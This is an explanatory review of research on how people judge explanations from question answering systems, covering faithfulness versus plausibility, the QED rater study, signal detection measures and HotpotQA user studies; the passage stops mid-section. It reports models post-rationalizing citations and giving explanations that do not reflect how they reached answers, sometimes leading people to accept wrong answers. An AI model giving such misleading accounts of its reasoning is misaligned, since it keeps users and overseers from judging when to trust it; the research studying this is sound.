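# How people judge the explanations given by question answering systems

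## What a rater can and cannot judge about an explanation

Question answering systems take a question in ordinary language and return an answer. Many also return an explanation, which in the broad sense is anything shown with an answer to say why the system gave it or why it is right. An explanation can be a highlighted passage, a few supporting facts, a link to a source, a sentence or two of justification, or a long step-by-step text that leads up to the answer. Researchers hope explanations help people decide when to believe the system. To test this, they show answers and explanations to raters, often crowdworkers, and collect their judgements. A rater can judge some things about an explanation by reading it. For others, the rater needs to see the source or know whether the answer is correct, and one requires access to the model itself.

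Question answering systems draw their answers from three places. In the simplest set-up, the system has to answer from a passage supplied with the question. A system can also search a large collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, and answer from what it retrieves. A large language model can also answer with no text supplied, from what training left in its parameters, loosely called its memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factual accuracy tests for language models, has a separate test for each because a model that answers well from a supplied document may do badly from memory, and vice versa. A rater can check an answer from a passage against that passage, but an answer from memory comes with nothing to check it against unless the system attaches a source afterwards.

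### One question, three explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations that people wrote or marked up, and finds three main classes: highlights, free text and structured explanations. A question that *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) works through can illustrate all three: "how many seats in university of michigan stadium". The passage introduces Michigan Stadium as the university's football stadium and the largest stadium in the United States, then gives the answer in the sentence "Its official capacity is 107,601."

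A structured explanation breaks the step from passage to answer into parts. The QED format, which Lamm and colleagues designed, gives the sentence that holds the answer, marks the answer inside it, and links phrases in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing (here "university of michigan stadium" and "Its"). It also gives the pattern that remains once those phrases are removed: if X's official capacity is some number, then X has that many seats. Each part is a separate claim that a reader can accept or dispute. For example, a reader who suspects that official capacity includes standing room can dispute the pattern and accept the other parts.

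A saliency map colours the words of the original text by their estimated influence on the answer, with the strongest colour for the most influential words. An algorithm makes the estimate, for instance from the model's attention weights. For the stadium question, the map might strongly colour "seats", "capacity" and "107,601", and faintly colour "largest". It doesn't show how capacity relates to seats, so the reader has to work that out.

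A generated explanation is text that a language model writes. For this answer, it could be "The passage gives the official capacity of Michigan Stadium as 107,601, so it has 107,601 seats." Such an explanation is very easy to read, but it may be only loosely related to the computation that produced the answer. The model, or a second model trained to write explanations, can write it after the answer is fixed, which makes it a post-hoc explanation, and nothing forces the text to match that computation.

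### Grounded, faithful, plausible, useful

Such an explanation can be good in at least four ways, which everyday speech does not distinguish. An answer or explanation is *grounded* if an identified source that the reader can inspect supports every claim in it. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. It is *plausible* if it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is true or faithful. It is *useful* if people who see it do a task better than people who do not.

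The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), whose opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* complained that researchers often confuse the two. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model predict that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made that prediction. However, much of the work on systems that cite sources uses "faithfulness" for what is called groundedness above, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone what a study measured.

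An answer can be grounded in the passage and still be false. If the passage misprinted the stadium's capacity as 170,601, an answer of 170,601 would be grounded but wrong.

A good source does not make an explanation faithful either. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin", and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its parameters and then attached a document that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so a rater who checks the citation will accept it either way. In their experiment, up to 57% of the citations were post-rationalized. Some systems always post-rationalize because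 they are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents to support it.

The opposite also occurs. A model may draw on a document, and cite it, although the document does not contain the statement. That citation is an honest trace of the process and gives no support at all. (Wallat and colleagues would not call it faithful, because their definition requires the document both to support the statement and to have a causal effect on it. Keeping the two conditions apart makes it easier to see which of them a given test has checked.)

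An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose saliency maps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. All of these maps misrepresent which words influenced the model. But users find the punctuation maps odd and distrust the answers that come with them, so they make better decisions.

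People may also misjudge how much a system helps them. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision support systems as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other.

### Keep the explanation, change the system

Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. They imagine a system A whose explanation reflects how it reached its answer and also convinces the user that the answer is right. They then replace A with a system B that reaches the same answer by a different process, and leave the explanation unchanged. The explanation is just as plausible, because the user sees the same thing as before, but it is no longer faithful, because it doesn't describe how B reached the answer.

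Suppose that A answers the stadium question by finding the sentence about capacity, working out what "Its" refers to, and returning the number. B returns the largest number in the passage whenever a question begins with "how many". Both give 107,601, and the structured explanation above fits both answers equally well, though it is faithful only to A. Their answers would differ on a passage where the largest number is a construction cost in dollars, because B would return that cost.

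Raters can respond only to what is on the screen, and A and B show the same thing, so even an expert has no basis for rating the explanation as more faithful under A than under B. Averaging over many raters does not provide one either. The thought experiment does not show how often plausibility and faithfulness diverge in real systems, but the citation result from Wallat and colleagues suggests that they can diverge often.

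Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, they argue, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write reference explanations to score others against. A person who writes down why 107,601 is right describes human reasoning, so closeness to that text is again a measure of plausibility. They also reject success at a task as a test of faithfulness, since the punctuation maps would pass it.

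Taken literally, the claim about understanding is too strong. The engineer who wrote program B understands it completely and can see at once from the code that the structured explanation does not describe it. A rater without the code is in the position the thought experiment describes, and so are most engineers when the system is a large neural network. The argument therefore holds for raters who see only the text, as raters in these studies normally do.

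Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an intervention on the model, such as erasing the words that a saliency map marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation method to pass such tests in every case, because an explanation simplifies the computation and inevitably leaves something out. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than stop at a single counterexample.

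In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning text affects a later one. They took step-by-step text that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for grade-school maths problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence after each deletion. Eighty people with university degrees then had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions. This is a demanding test, and some of the dependencies probably concern what the model writes next more than how it solves the problem. In one item, for example, the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down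 step by step." However, participants could earn a cash bonus, and those who spent longer on a question did no better on it.

Two sentences in an explanation can look alike but affect the model's answer differently. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found two steps in a solution to a geometry problem where the model proposes, in similar words, to check for an earlier mistake. They had the model complete the solution many times from before and after each step. One step made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, and the other raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

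### Three ways of asking people

Raters can still measure plausibility, groundedness and usefulness. Ratings, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, measure plausibility, which is how convincing, clear or helpful an explanation seems. To check groundedness, researchers also give raters the source and ask whether it supports what the answer and the explanation state. This takes longer because raters have to read the source. To measure usefulness, researchers have to set a task, such as deciding which answers to trust, give the explanation to only some people, and compare how well the two groups do. They need to know the correct result to score the task.

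An explanation's score also depends on who reads it, so it applies only to a particular group of readers. Schuff and colleagues note that a saliency map may suit a developer who wants to improve the system but burden a lay user who has never seen one, and that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with the people who will use them, doing their actual work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. *Human-grounded* evaluation also tests them with people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation replaces people with a formal score, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people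 have validated the kind of model in question. "Grounded" here describes the basis of the evaluation, not whether sources support the explanation, so participants in a human-grounded study may rate an unsupported explanation highly. An experiment in which crowdworkers judge answers to questions they never asked is human-grounded, and it gives weaker evidence about people who need the answer than an application-grounded study would.

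The simplest human-grounded method that Doshi-Velez and Kim list is a forced choice between two explanations, which is a rating in another form. Another is *forward simulation*, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If an explanation led people to expect that program B returns the largest number in a passage, they would foresee its mistakes as well as its successes. Forward simulation is a partial exception to the rule that people cannot help assess faithfulness, because it checks their predictions against the model's behaviour instead of asking for their opinion of the explanation. It still cannot prove an explanation faithful, since two different processes can produce the same outputs.

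### Error detection

The task that most resembles ordinary use of a question answering system is error detection. A person sees a question, the system's answer and perhaps an explanation, and accepts or rejects the answer. The researcher knows which answers are right. Two rates describe what happened, the correct acceptance rate H and the wrong acceptance rate F:

H = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

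F = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

A perfect user has H = 1 and F = 0. Somebody who accepts everything has H = 1 and F = 1. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, also depends on p, the share of the system's answers that are right:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

When half the answers are right, this comes to 0.5 + (H − F) ÷ 2.

People's accuracy can change just because they become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates that willingness from the ability to distinguish cases where yes is correct from cases where it isn't. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of juries, where different instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

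The theory supposes that every answer leaves the person with some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the person accepts the answer when this impression passes a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, so a plot of them shows two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

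d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A d′ of 1 corresponds to picking the right answer 76% of the time when a right and a wrong one stand side by side. Leniency is a matter of where the threshold lies:

leniency = [z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

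The bias score is zero for a person who favours neither response and positive for one who leans towards accepting. Stanislaw and Todorov reverse its sign and call the result c, so a lenient person has a negative score in papers that report c.

An invented example shows why acceptance of right and wrong answers should be measured separately. A system gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without explanations, people accept 69 of the right answers and 31 of the wrong ones. When the system adds a fluent rationale under each answer, they accept 84 right answers and 50 wrong ones. When it instead marks the relevant sentence in the source, they accept 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

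| | No explanation | Fluent rationale | Marked sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate H | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Wrong acceptance rate F | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Leniency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 69% | 67% | 84% |
| Accuracy if 80% of answers are right | 69% | 77% | 84% |

The rationale and the marked sentence raise H by the same amount, so a study that used only right answers would not show the difference between them. But the rationale only makes people more lenient, since d′ stays at 0.99. Accuracy can also be misleading. When the system is right 80% of the time, the same rationale raises people's accuracy from 69% to 77%, which makes it look useful, but they would reach 80% by accepting every answer without reading it.

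Sensitivity (d′) is independent of leniency only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and accept-or-reject data cannot show whether they are. Otherwise, d′ changes as people become more lenient, so a small difference in d′ between two groups with very different leniency is weak evidence of a real difference in sensitivity. Also, z is infinite when an acceptance rate is exactly 0 or 1, which can easily happen when each person judges only a few answers. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, separately for right and wrong answers, before calculating the rates.

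*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ten datasets of people who received advice from an AI system. The tasks included recognising skin cancer and deepfakes, but not question answering. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a leniency of about −0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. Four of the datasets also included conditions with explanations, 16 in all, with more than 50,000 decisions. These showed no clear pattern in sensitivity or leniency.

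## Structured explanations: the QED rater study

Lamm and colleagues designed the QED format partly to help people catch a system's mistakes. If an explanation sets out every step from the passage to a wrong answer, at least one step must be false, and a reader can look for it. They tested this in 2020 with an error detection task. People caught slightly more wrong answers when they saw QED explanations, but their overall accuracy was hardly higher than when they saw a single highlighted sentence.

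### Finding the false step

The film *Howl's Moving Castle* makes a convenient example because it shares its title with the novel it is based on. Suppose that someone asks "who wrote the film howl's moving castle", and that the passage reads: "Howl's Moving Castle is a 2004 animated film written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki ..." The system answers "Diana Wynne Jones". A QED explanation of that answer takes the same steps as the one for the stadium question:

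1. The sentence that is supposed to give the answer is the second one.
2. The link joins "the film howl's moving castle" to "the novel of the same name", which have to be the same thing for Jones to be the answer.
3. The pattern that remains without those phrases is that if X was written by Jones, then Jones wrote X. This step holds.

The second step is false, since a film is not a novel. Someone who skims the highlighted sentence finds "written by" followed by a name, and may well accept the answer. An explanation that links the film to the novel shows the mistake directly.

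Two items from the study show the same distinction. In one, the link fails because the White House and the State Capitol Building are different buildings, so the answer is wrong. In the other, the links are sound, but the third step fails because the sentence counts people over 65 and the question asks about people over 50.

The way an annotator draws the links can change which step fails. In the film example, an annotator could link "the film howl's moving castle" to "It", which does refer to the film. That link is true, so the third step fails instead, because Jones did not necessarily write a film based on her novel.

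Checking links also takes some reading. Wikipedia sentences depend heavily on the sentences before them, so the format lets annotators link a name in the question to a pronoun or to a phrase that needs context to be complete. In "Grace VanderWaal was announced as the winner", for instance, "the winner" means the winner of the eleventh season of *America's Got Talent*. Only 12% of the 100 links that Lamm and colleagues examined joined identical words.

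### What the format covers

Lamm and colleagues applied the format to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. They used questions where an earlier annotator had marked a passage and a short answer, and left out tables. Three of the paper's authors annotated 8,991 examples, spending about two minutes on each. They judged that about 10% had no valid short answer in the passage after all. Of the rest, 77% had a valid QED explanation.

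The other 23% mostly need more than one sentence. A multi-hop question, for example, needs a second sentence to connect the thing it asks about to the sentence with the answer. A question with several answers may need a separate explanation for each one. The format also doesn't cover yes/no questions, because the sentence has to confirm or contradict the question and has no phrase to pick out as the answer. Lamm and colleagues think the format could be extended to all of these.

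The 77% is not a sharp figure. When all three annotators sorted the same 100 examples, they agreed on average 74% of the time about whether an example had a valid answer and fitted the format. One of them applied the single-sentence rule more strictly than the others. They agreed better on the links themselves, with an F1 of 84 where both annotators thought an example fitted. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of right links that are found.)

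### The experiment

The 354 raters were native English speakers living in the United States, with no training in the task. They all saw a question, a passage and a highlighted answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. One group (121 people) saw only these, a second (117) also saw the supporting sentence highlighted, and a third (116) saw both the highlighted sentence and the links between it and the question. Each person judged about 40 answers, for a total of 14,115 judgements. Raters were told not to search the web and were warned that the system was wrong about half the time.

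Lamm and colleagues chose 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones. The wrong answers came from a 2019 model based on BERT, an early language model, in cases where it was confident although the passage contained no answer. Annotators had marked the right answers in passages where the same model was not confident of finding any. This selection made the task hard, and many of the wrong answers are wrong for subtle reasons.

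| | Answer only | Sentence | QED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 90.4% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 55.7% | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| Leniency | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Sensitivity and leniency in the table follow from each group's acceptance rates, by the formulas given earlier.

All three groups of raters were very lenient. Lamm and colleagues report that raters called roughly 71% of the answers correct (70.5% to 73.1% across the groups), although they knew that about half were wrong. Even with QED explanations, they accepted half of the wrong answers. Even the wrong answer that raters caught most often was misjudged more often than the average right answer.

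The explanations made little difference by comparison. Out of 100 wrong answers, the QED group caught about five more than the answer-only group and two or three more than the sentence group. But it also rejected about two more right answers out of 100 than the sentence group. Lamm and colleagues suggest that people become less willing to call an answer correct as the explanation gets more complex. The figures fit that suggestion, since the QED group accepted fewer answers than the sentence group and was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

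If the acceptance rates stayed the same, raters would judge answers more accurately with the plain sentence than with QED whenever more than about 59% of the answers were right. If 80% were right, raters' accuracy would be about 83% with the sentence, 82% with QED and 81% with the answer alone. Accepting every answer would give 80%.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call QED's improvement marginal and point out that the QED study lacked a stronger baseline, such as showing people the model's calibrated confidence.

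If the links help people by exposing false links, they should help most with wrong answers that rest on a false link. The QED group caught 51.0% of these and the sentence group caught 48.0%, a gain of 3.0 percentage points. For wrong answers whose third step fails, the figures were 48.2% and 46.1%, a gain of 2.1 points. The gain was larger for false links, as expected, but the difference is far too small to show that people used the links as intended.

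### The statistical model

The 14,115 judgements are not independent, because each rater judged many answers and many raters judged each answer. A few very careful raters in one group, or a few very easy questions, could distort a simple comparison. Lamm and colleagues therefore fitted a generalised linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the effect of each kind of explanation while allowing for differences between raters and between questions.

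The model works in log-odds. If p is the probability that a rater judges an answer rightly, the log-odds are

x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and so p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A log-odds of 0 means an even chance. For a wrong answer with no explanation, the model estimates a log-odds of −0.31, or a probability of about 42%. Highlighting the sentence raises that estimate by 0.15 to −0.16 (about 46%), while QED raises it by 0.25 to −0.06 (about 49%). These probabilities differ a little from the raw averages because they describe a typical rater and a typical question.

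The gain from QED over the bare answer is statistically significant (p = 0.015) and the gain from the sentence is not quite (p = 0.08), but this doesn't show that QED beats the sentence. The two gains differ by 0.10, and each has a standard deviation of 0.11. The groups are about the same size, so a direct comparison of QED with the sentence should be about as uncertain, and the difference could easily be chance.

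The choice of question mattered far more than the explanation. In the model, question difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.90. With no explanation, a typical rater would catch the wrong answer about 64% of the time on a question one standard deviation easier than average, and about 23% of the time on a question one standard deviation harder.

Lamm and colleagues also report that QED explanations caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy on right answers. The claim remains in the journal version, published in August 2021, but the raw rates show no drop. Raters accepted 90.4% of right answers without an explanation and 90.6% with QED.

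The most likely reason is that one coefficient is misinterpreted in the paper's text. For right answers, the paper lists coefficients of 2.94 with no explanation, 3.04 with the sentence and 2.69 with QED. If these are totals above the baseline of −0.31, QED lowered the log-odds by 0.25. But 2.69 may instead be what a right answer adds to QED's general gain of 0.25. The log-odds with QED are then −0.31 + 0.25 + 2.69 = 2.63, the same as with no explanation (−0.31 + 2.94). On this second reading, the sentence raises the log-odds on right answers by 0.25, close to the 0.26 implied by the rise in the raw rate from 90.4% to 92.4%. The second reading fits the data much better. If it is correct, QED made no difference on right answers compared with showing the answer alone.

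### Links written by hand and links written by models

Lamm and colleagues told raters who saw explanations that the system had used them to produce its answers, but they had written the explanations by hand to imitate a hypothetical model that reasons in QED steps. For each wrong answer, they linked the phrases that would have to refer to the same thing if the answer were correct. So when an answer depended on a false link, the explanation always showed that link.

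Lamm and colleagues present the result as evidence of how useful QED explanations might be if a system produced them faithfully. The explanations in the study were not faithful, because the BERT model that gave the wrong answers did not reach them through the steps shown. A real system might also give a wrong answer with an explanation that leaves out the false step. The study is close to a best case for the format, which makes the small gain more discouraging.

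The models of the time could not write such explanations reliably. Lamm and colleagues trained two, based on SpanBERT and T5, to find the links when given the correct answer, and both reached an F1 of about 64. They did not test the models on explaining wrong answers.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, later tested links that language models wrote themselves. Their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, prompts a model to repeat the question with its key facts tagged, then tag the phrases in its step-by-step answer that rely on those facts. The reader sees matching colours in the question and the answer. These links differ slightly from QED's because they connect the question to the model's own reasoning rather than to a source.

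Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to maths word problems and reading comprehension questions, with two minutes per answer. The answers came from 2024 language models, and half were wrong. Some students saw the coloured highlights, and the others saw the same text without them.

Students accepted 84.5% of the right answers with highlights and 78.8% without, but they caught only 54.8% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 72.2% without. Highlights lowered their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from about 1.39 to 1.14, and raised their leniency, or tendency to accept answers, from about 0.11 to 0.45. Students also decided faster with highlights, in 47 seconds on average instead of 62. The groups were small and people varied widely, so the evidence that highlights made students miss more wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they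 helped students accept right ones.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because language models are right far more often than they are wrong. By their figures, highlights raise accuracy when more than about 75% of the answers are right. The gain would come from people accepting more right answers, but they would also accept many more wrong ones.

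The way the links were made may explain why highlights misled people here but not in the QED study. A solution to a maths problem can copy every number correctly from the question but subtract where it should add. Its links are all correct, and they make the wrong answer look well supported. The hand-written QED links for the White House item drew attention to the error instead.

### Ratings of explanations over a knowledge graph

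Some systems answer from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as labelled connections between things. They have to turn the question into a formal query, and there may be no passage to highlight. Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh (2020), in *QA2Explanation*, worked with a system that converts the question in stages, with a separate component for each. Given "Did Tesla win a nobel prize in physics?", it should match "Tesla" to the entry for Nikola Tesla, match "win" to the relation "award", and then build the query.

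They added a short explanation of what each component did. A classifier predicts whether the component succeeded, returned nothing or made a mistake, and this prediction determines which of 11 hand-written templates appears. One template shows the user which words the component recognised and which entry it matched them to.

Shekarpour and colleagues evaluated the explanations by showing 80 people ten questions without explanations, then the same ten with them. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they felt the answer was justified, had learned how the system works, felt involved, and would accept the system in future. Ratings on all four were higher with explanations. Shekarpour and colleagues call the increase significant in their abstract, but they report no significance test.

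The survey has other weaknesses. The respondents came from the authors' own network, including a graduate class on the semantic web, a field that works with knowledge graphs. They all saw the explanations second, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The ten questions covered only cases that the classifier had predicted correctly, although its accuracy ranged from 49% to 64% depending on the component. In ordinary use, many explanations would describe a failed stage as a success or the reverse.

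The raters did not have to decide whether an answer was right, although some of the ten answers were wrong. Higher acceptance could mean that people understood the system better or had only become more lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings. An error detection task would have suited these explanations well, since the templates partly depend on whether a component has made a mistake.

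*Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2025), a more recent study of the same kind of system, still relies on ratings. It compared templates with explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three experts scored them from 1 to 5. For explanations of the queries that components send, templates averaged 3.67 for both correctness and usefulness, while GPT-4, given two examples to imitate, averaged 4.72 for correctness and 4.11 for usefulness. For explanations of what the components return, the scores were nearly equal, at 3.70 for templates and 3.71 for GPT-4. The correctness scores are some evidence of accuracy, because experts can compare an explanation with the query it describes. The usefulness scores are the experts' opinions of how well the explanations aid understanding, and the study did not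 test this by having them use the explanations in a task.

People can detect errors made by such systems. *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes EXPLAIGNN, which answers questions in a conversation using a mixture of sources, including a knowledge base. Crowdworkers saw its interpretation of the question and five pieces of evidence, and judged whether each of 1,200 answers was correct. Half were wrong. The researchers removed judgements that people attributed to prior knowledge, common sense or an unclear question. Of the remaining 771, 76.1% were correct. People were right 79% of the time when they said they were certain, and 64% when they said they were uncertain. Everyone saw the evidence, so the study doesn't measure how much it helped compared with seeing the answer alone.

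## Supporting facts: human ratings against leaderboard scores on HotpotQA

Studies with raters, like the one on QED, are slow and expensive, so developers usually evaluate explanations without them. They compare a system's explanation with one that an annotator marked and calculate a proxy score, which stands in for human judgement automatically. HotpotQA, a benchmark released in 2018, has a public leaderboard that ranks systems by such a score. In 2020 and 2022, Hendrik Schuff and co-workers tested whether systems with better scores give people more helpful explanations. They found no clear relation, but both studies were small. The systems they tested date from about 2019 to 2022.

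### The task and its score

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two related articles and asked them to write a question that needs both. One question was "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The article on this basketball tournament names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the article on Hield gives his team, the Sacramento Kings. The crowdworkers also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer.

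In the version of the task that Schuff and co-workers used, a system receives a question and ten paragraphs: the two that the question was written from and eight distractors found by searching for the question's words. The system has to return an answer and the sentences that support it. HotpotQA covers the multi-hop questions that the QED format leaves out, but its explanations are simpler because they list sentences without showing how one leads to the next.

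F1 measures how well the returned sentences match the marked ones, as it did for QED links, here on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines precision P, the share of returned sentences that the annotator also marked, with recall R, the share of marked sentences that the system returned:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The answer has its own precision and recall, calculated on words. For the joint score, Yang and colleagues multiply the two precisions and the two recalls, then calculate F1 from the products. The leaderboard ranks systems by this joint F1, averaged over the test questions. To score well, a system needs to give a good answer and identify the marked facts.

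People do not always mark the same supporting facts. For the *HotpotQA* paper, at least three more crowdworkers redid each of 1,000 examples. The original worker's facts exactly matched even the closest new set only 61.5% of the time, with an average F1 of 0.90. By 2022 the best leaderboard systems reached an F1 of about 0.89, so they could improve very little before the score would mostly reflect one annotator's habits.

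### A right answer with the wrong facts

*F1 is Not Enough!* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) gives an example about Ghanzi, in Botswana. The system answers correctly but returns only one of the two facts a reader needs to reach the answer, along with an irrelevant sentence. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so the supporting-fact F1 is 0.5. Joint-F1 is also 0.5 because the answer is perfect.

But the system left out the fact that contains the answer, so the reader cannot check the answer at all. If it had left out the other fact instead, the reader would at least have found the answer in its source. F1 would still be 0.5, because it counts missing sentences regardless of what they contain.

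Schuff, Adel and Vu found two faults of this kind when they read the outputs of two HotpotQA systems. *Silent facts* are sentences that the system uses but doesn't show. The Ghanzi answer depends on one, because these systems copy their answers from the text and the explanation left out the sentence they copied from. *Unused facts* are sentences that the system shows but that are unrelated to its answer. Both faults can arise because one part of the system predicts the answer and another predicts the facts. Training compares each part with its own annotations, and nothing requires the two outputs to be consistent with each other.

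F1 is also a poor measure of an explanation when the answer is wrong. A system might return exactly the sentence that led to its wrong answer, which would let the reader see the mistake. This explanation could still score 0, because the annotator marked only the facts that support the right answer.

To measure how well answers and facts fit together, Schuff, Adel and Vu propose two scores that need no annotations. The answer-location score, LocA, is based on where the answers lie:

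LocA = I ÷ (A + O)

Here A is the number of answers, I is the number that lie inside a returned fact and O is the number that lie outside all of them. Some answers come from article titles, which are never supporting facts. These answers count towards neither I nor O. For a system that Qi and colleagues published in 2019, about 67 out of 100 answers lay inside the returned facts and 12 outside, which gives 67 ÷ 112, or about 0.60.

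The second score, FARM, is the share of answers that change when up to k of the returned facts are deleted, divided by one plus the share that change when up to k other sentences are deleted. A high FARM means that the answer depends on the sentences shown and little else. Because FARM measures how changes to the input affect the model's answers, it is evidence about faithfulness. LocA only measures whether the answer appears somewhere in the explanation, so a system could get a nearly perfect LocA by returning every sentence it was given.

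### The 2020 user study

Schuff, Adel and Vu also built two modified versions of the 2019 system. The *Select & Forget* version first chooses the supporting facts, then erases the rest of the text before it looks for an answer. The *regularised* version keeps the original design but adds a penalty during training that depends on whether the answer and the facts are both correct.

Forty people took part in an error detection task. Each saw 25 questions with answers and facts from one of four sources: the 2019 system, either of the two new versions, or the annotations. The researchers discarded 12% of the responses because people answered too fast or too slowly, or already knew the answer.

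| | 2019 system | Select & Forget | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-F1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LocA | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Correct judgements, compared with 2019 system | – | +9.2 points | +10.8 points |
| Wrong answers accepted, compared with 2019 system | – | −9.3 points | −6.4 points |
| Overestimation of the system's accuracy | 2.9 points | −6.4 points | 0.9 points |

People judged answers more accurately with both new versions, although both had a lower joint-F1. Ranking the three systems by joint-F1 gives the reverse of their order by how accurately people judged their answers. LocA is a better guide, because people accepted fewer wrong answers from systems with a higher LocA.

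However, the figures for wrong answers fit the others in the table only if they are shares of all judgements. Unlike the wrong acceptance rate, which counts wrong answers only, they depend partly on how many wrong answers each system gave. A system that made fewer mistakes on these 25 questions would have looked better even if its explanations helped no more than the other systems' did.

The regularised version also returned more text. Its recall on supporting facts rose from 85% to 93%, but its precision fell from 78% to 67%. People may have judged its answers better simply because they saw more of the source.

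The study had about ten people for each source of answers, and Schuff, Adel and Vu report no significance tests. Their comparison of scores covers only three systems, which can be ranked in six ways. An unrelated score therefore has a one-in-six chance of matching a human measure's ranking exactly, and the same chance of reversing it. They compared 19 automatic scores with ten human measures, so many of the matches could be coincidence.

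### Ratings of fifteen systems

Two years later, Schuff and colleagues ran a broader study for *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, the paper with the thought experiment about systems A and B. They used ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard, ranging from first place to 63rd, with one unranked, and five synthetic systems that combined right or random answers with different sets of facts.

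Seventy-five crowdworkers in the United States took part, with five assigned to each system. Each rated 25 questions drawn at random from a pool of 100. For the question "Like cereal, Horilka is made from?", for example, they saw the answer "distilled from grain" along with a sentence about how horilka is made and a definition of cereal. Raters were told to rely only on the explanation.

| Measure | What it records | Scale |
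|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "The answer is correct." | Incorrect or correct |
| Utility | "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." | 1 to 7 |
| Consistency | Whether the explanation helps the rater "understand how the model came up with its answer" | 1 to 7 |
| Usability | Four statements on whether the system meets the rater's needs, is frustrating, is easy to use and takes too long to correct | 0 to 100 |
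| Mental effort | Effort needed to decide whether answers are correct | 1 to 9 |
| Completion time | Seconds per question | – |

Raters gave usability and effort ratings once, at the end. The consistency statement is about something close to faithfulness, but raters saw only the text, so their answers measure plausibility.

The synthetic systems give the clearest results because each was designed so that its answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The share of answers that raters marked as correct is therefore the rate at which they accepted right answers or wrong ones, depending on the system.

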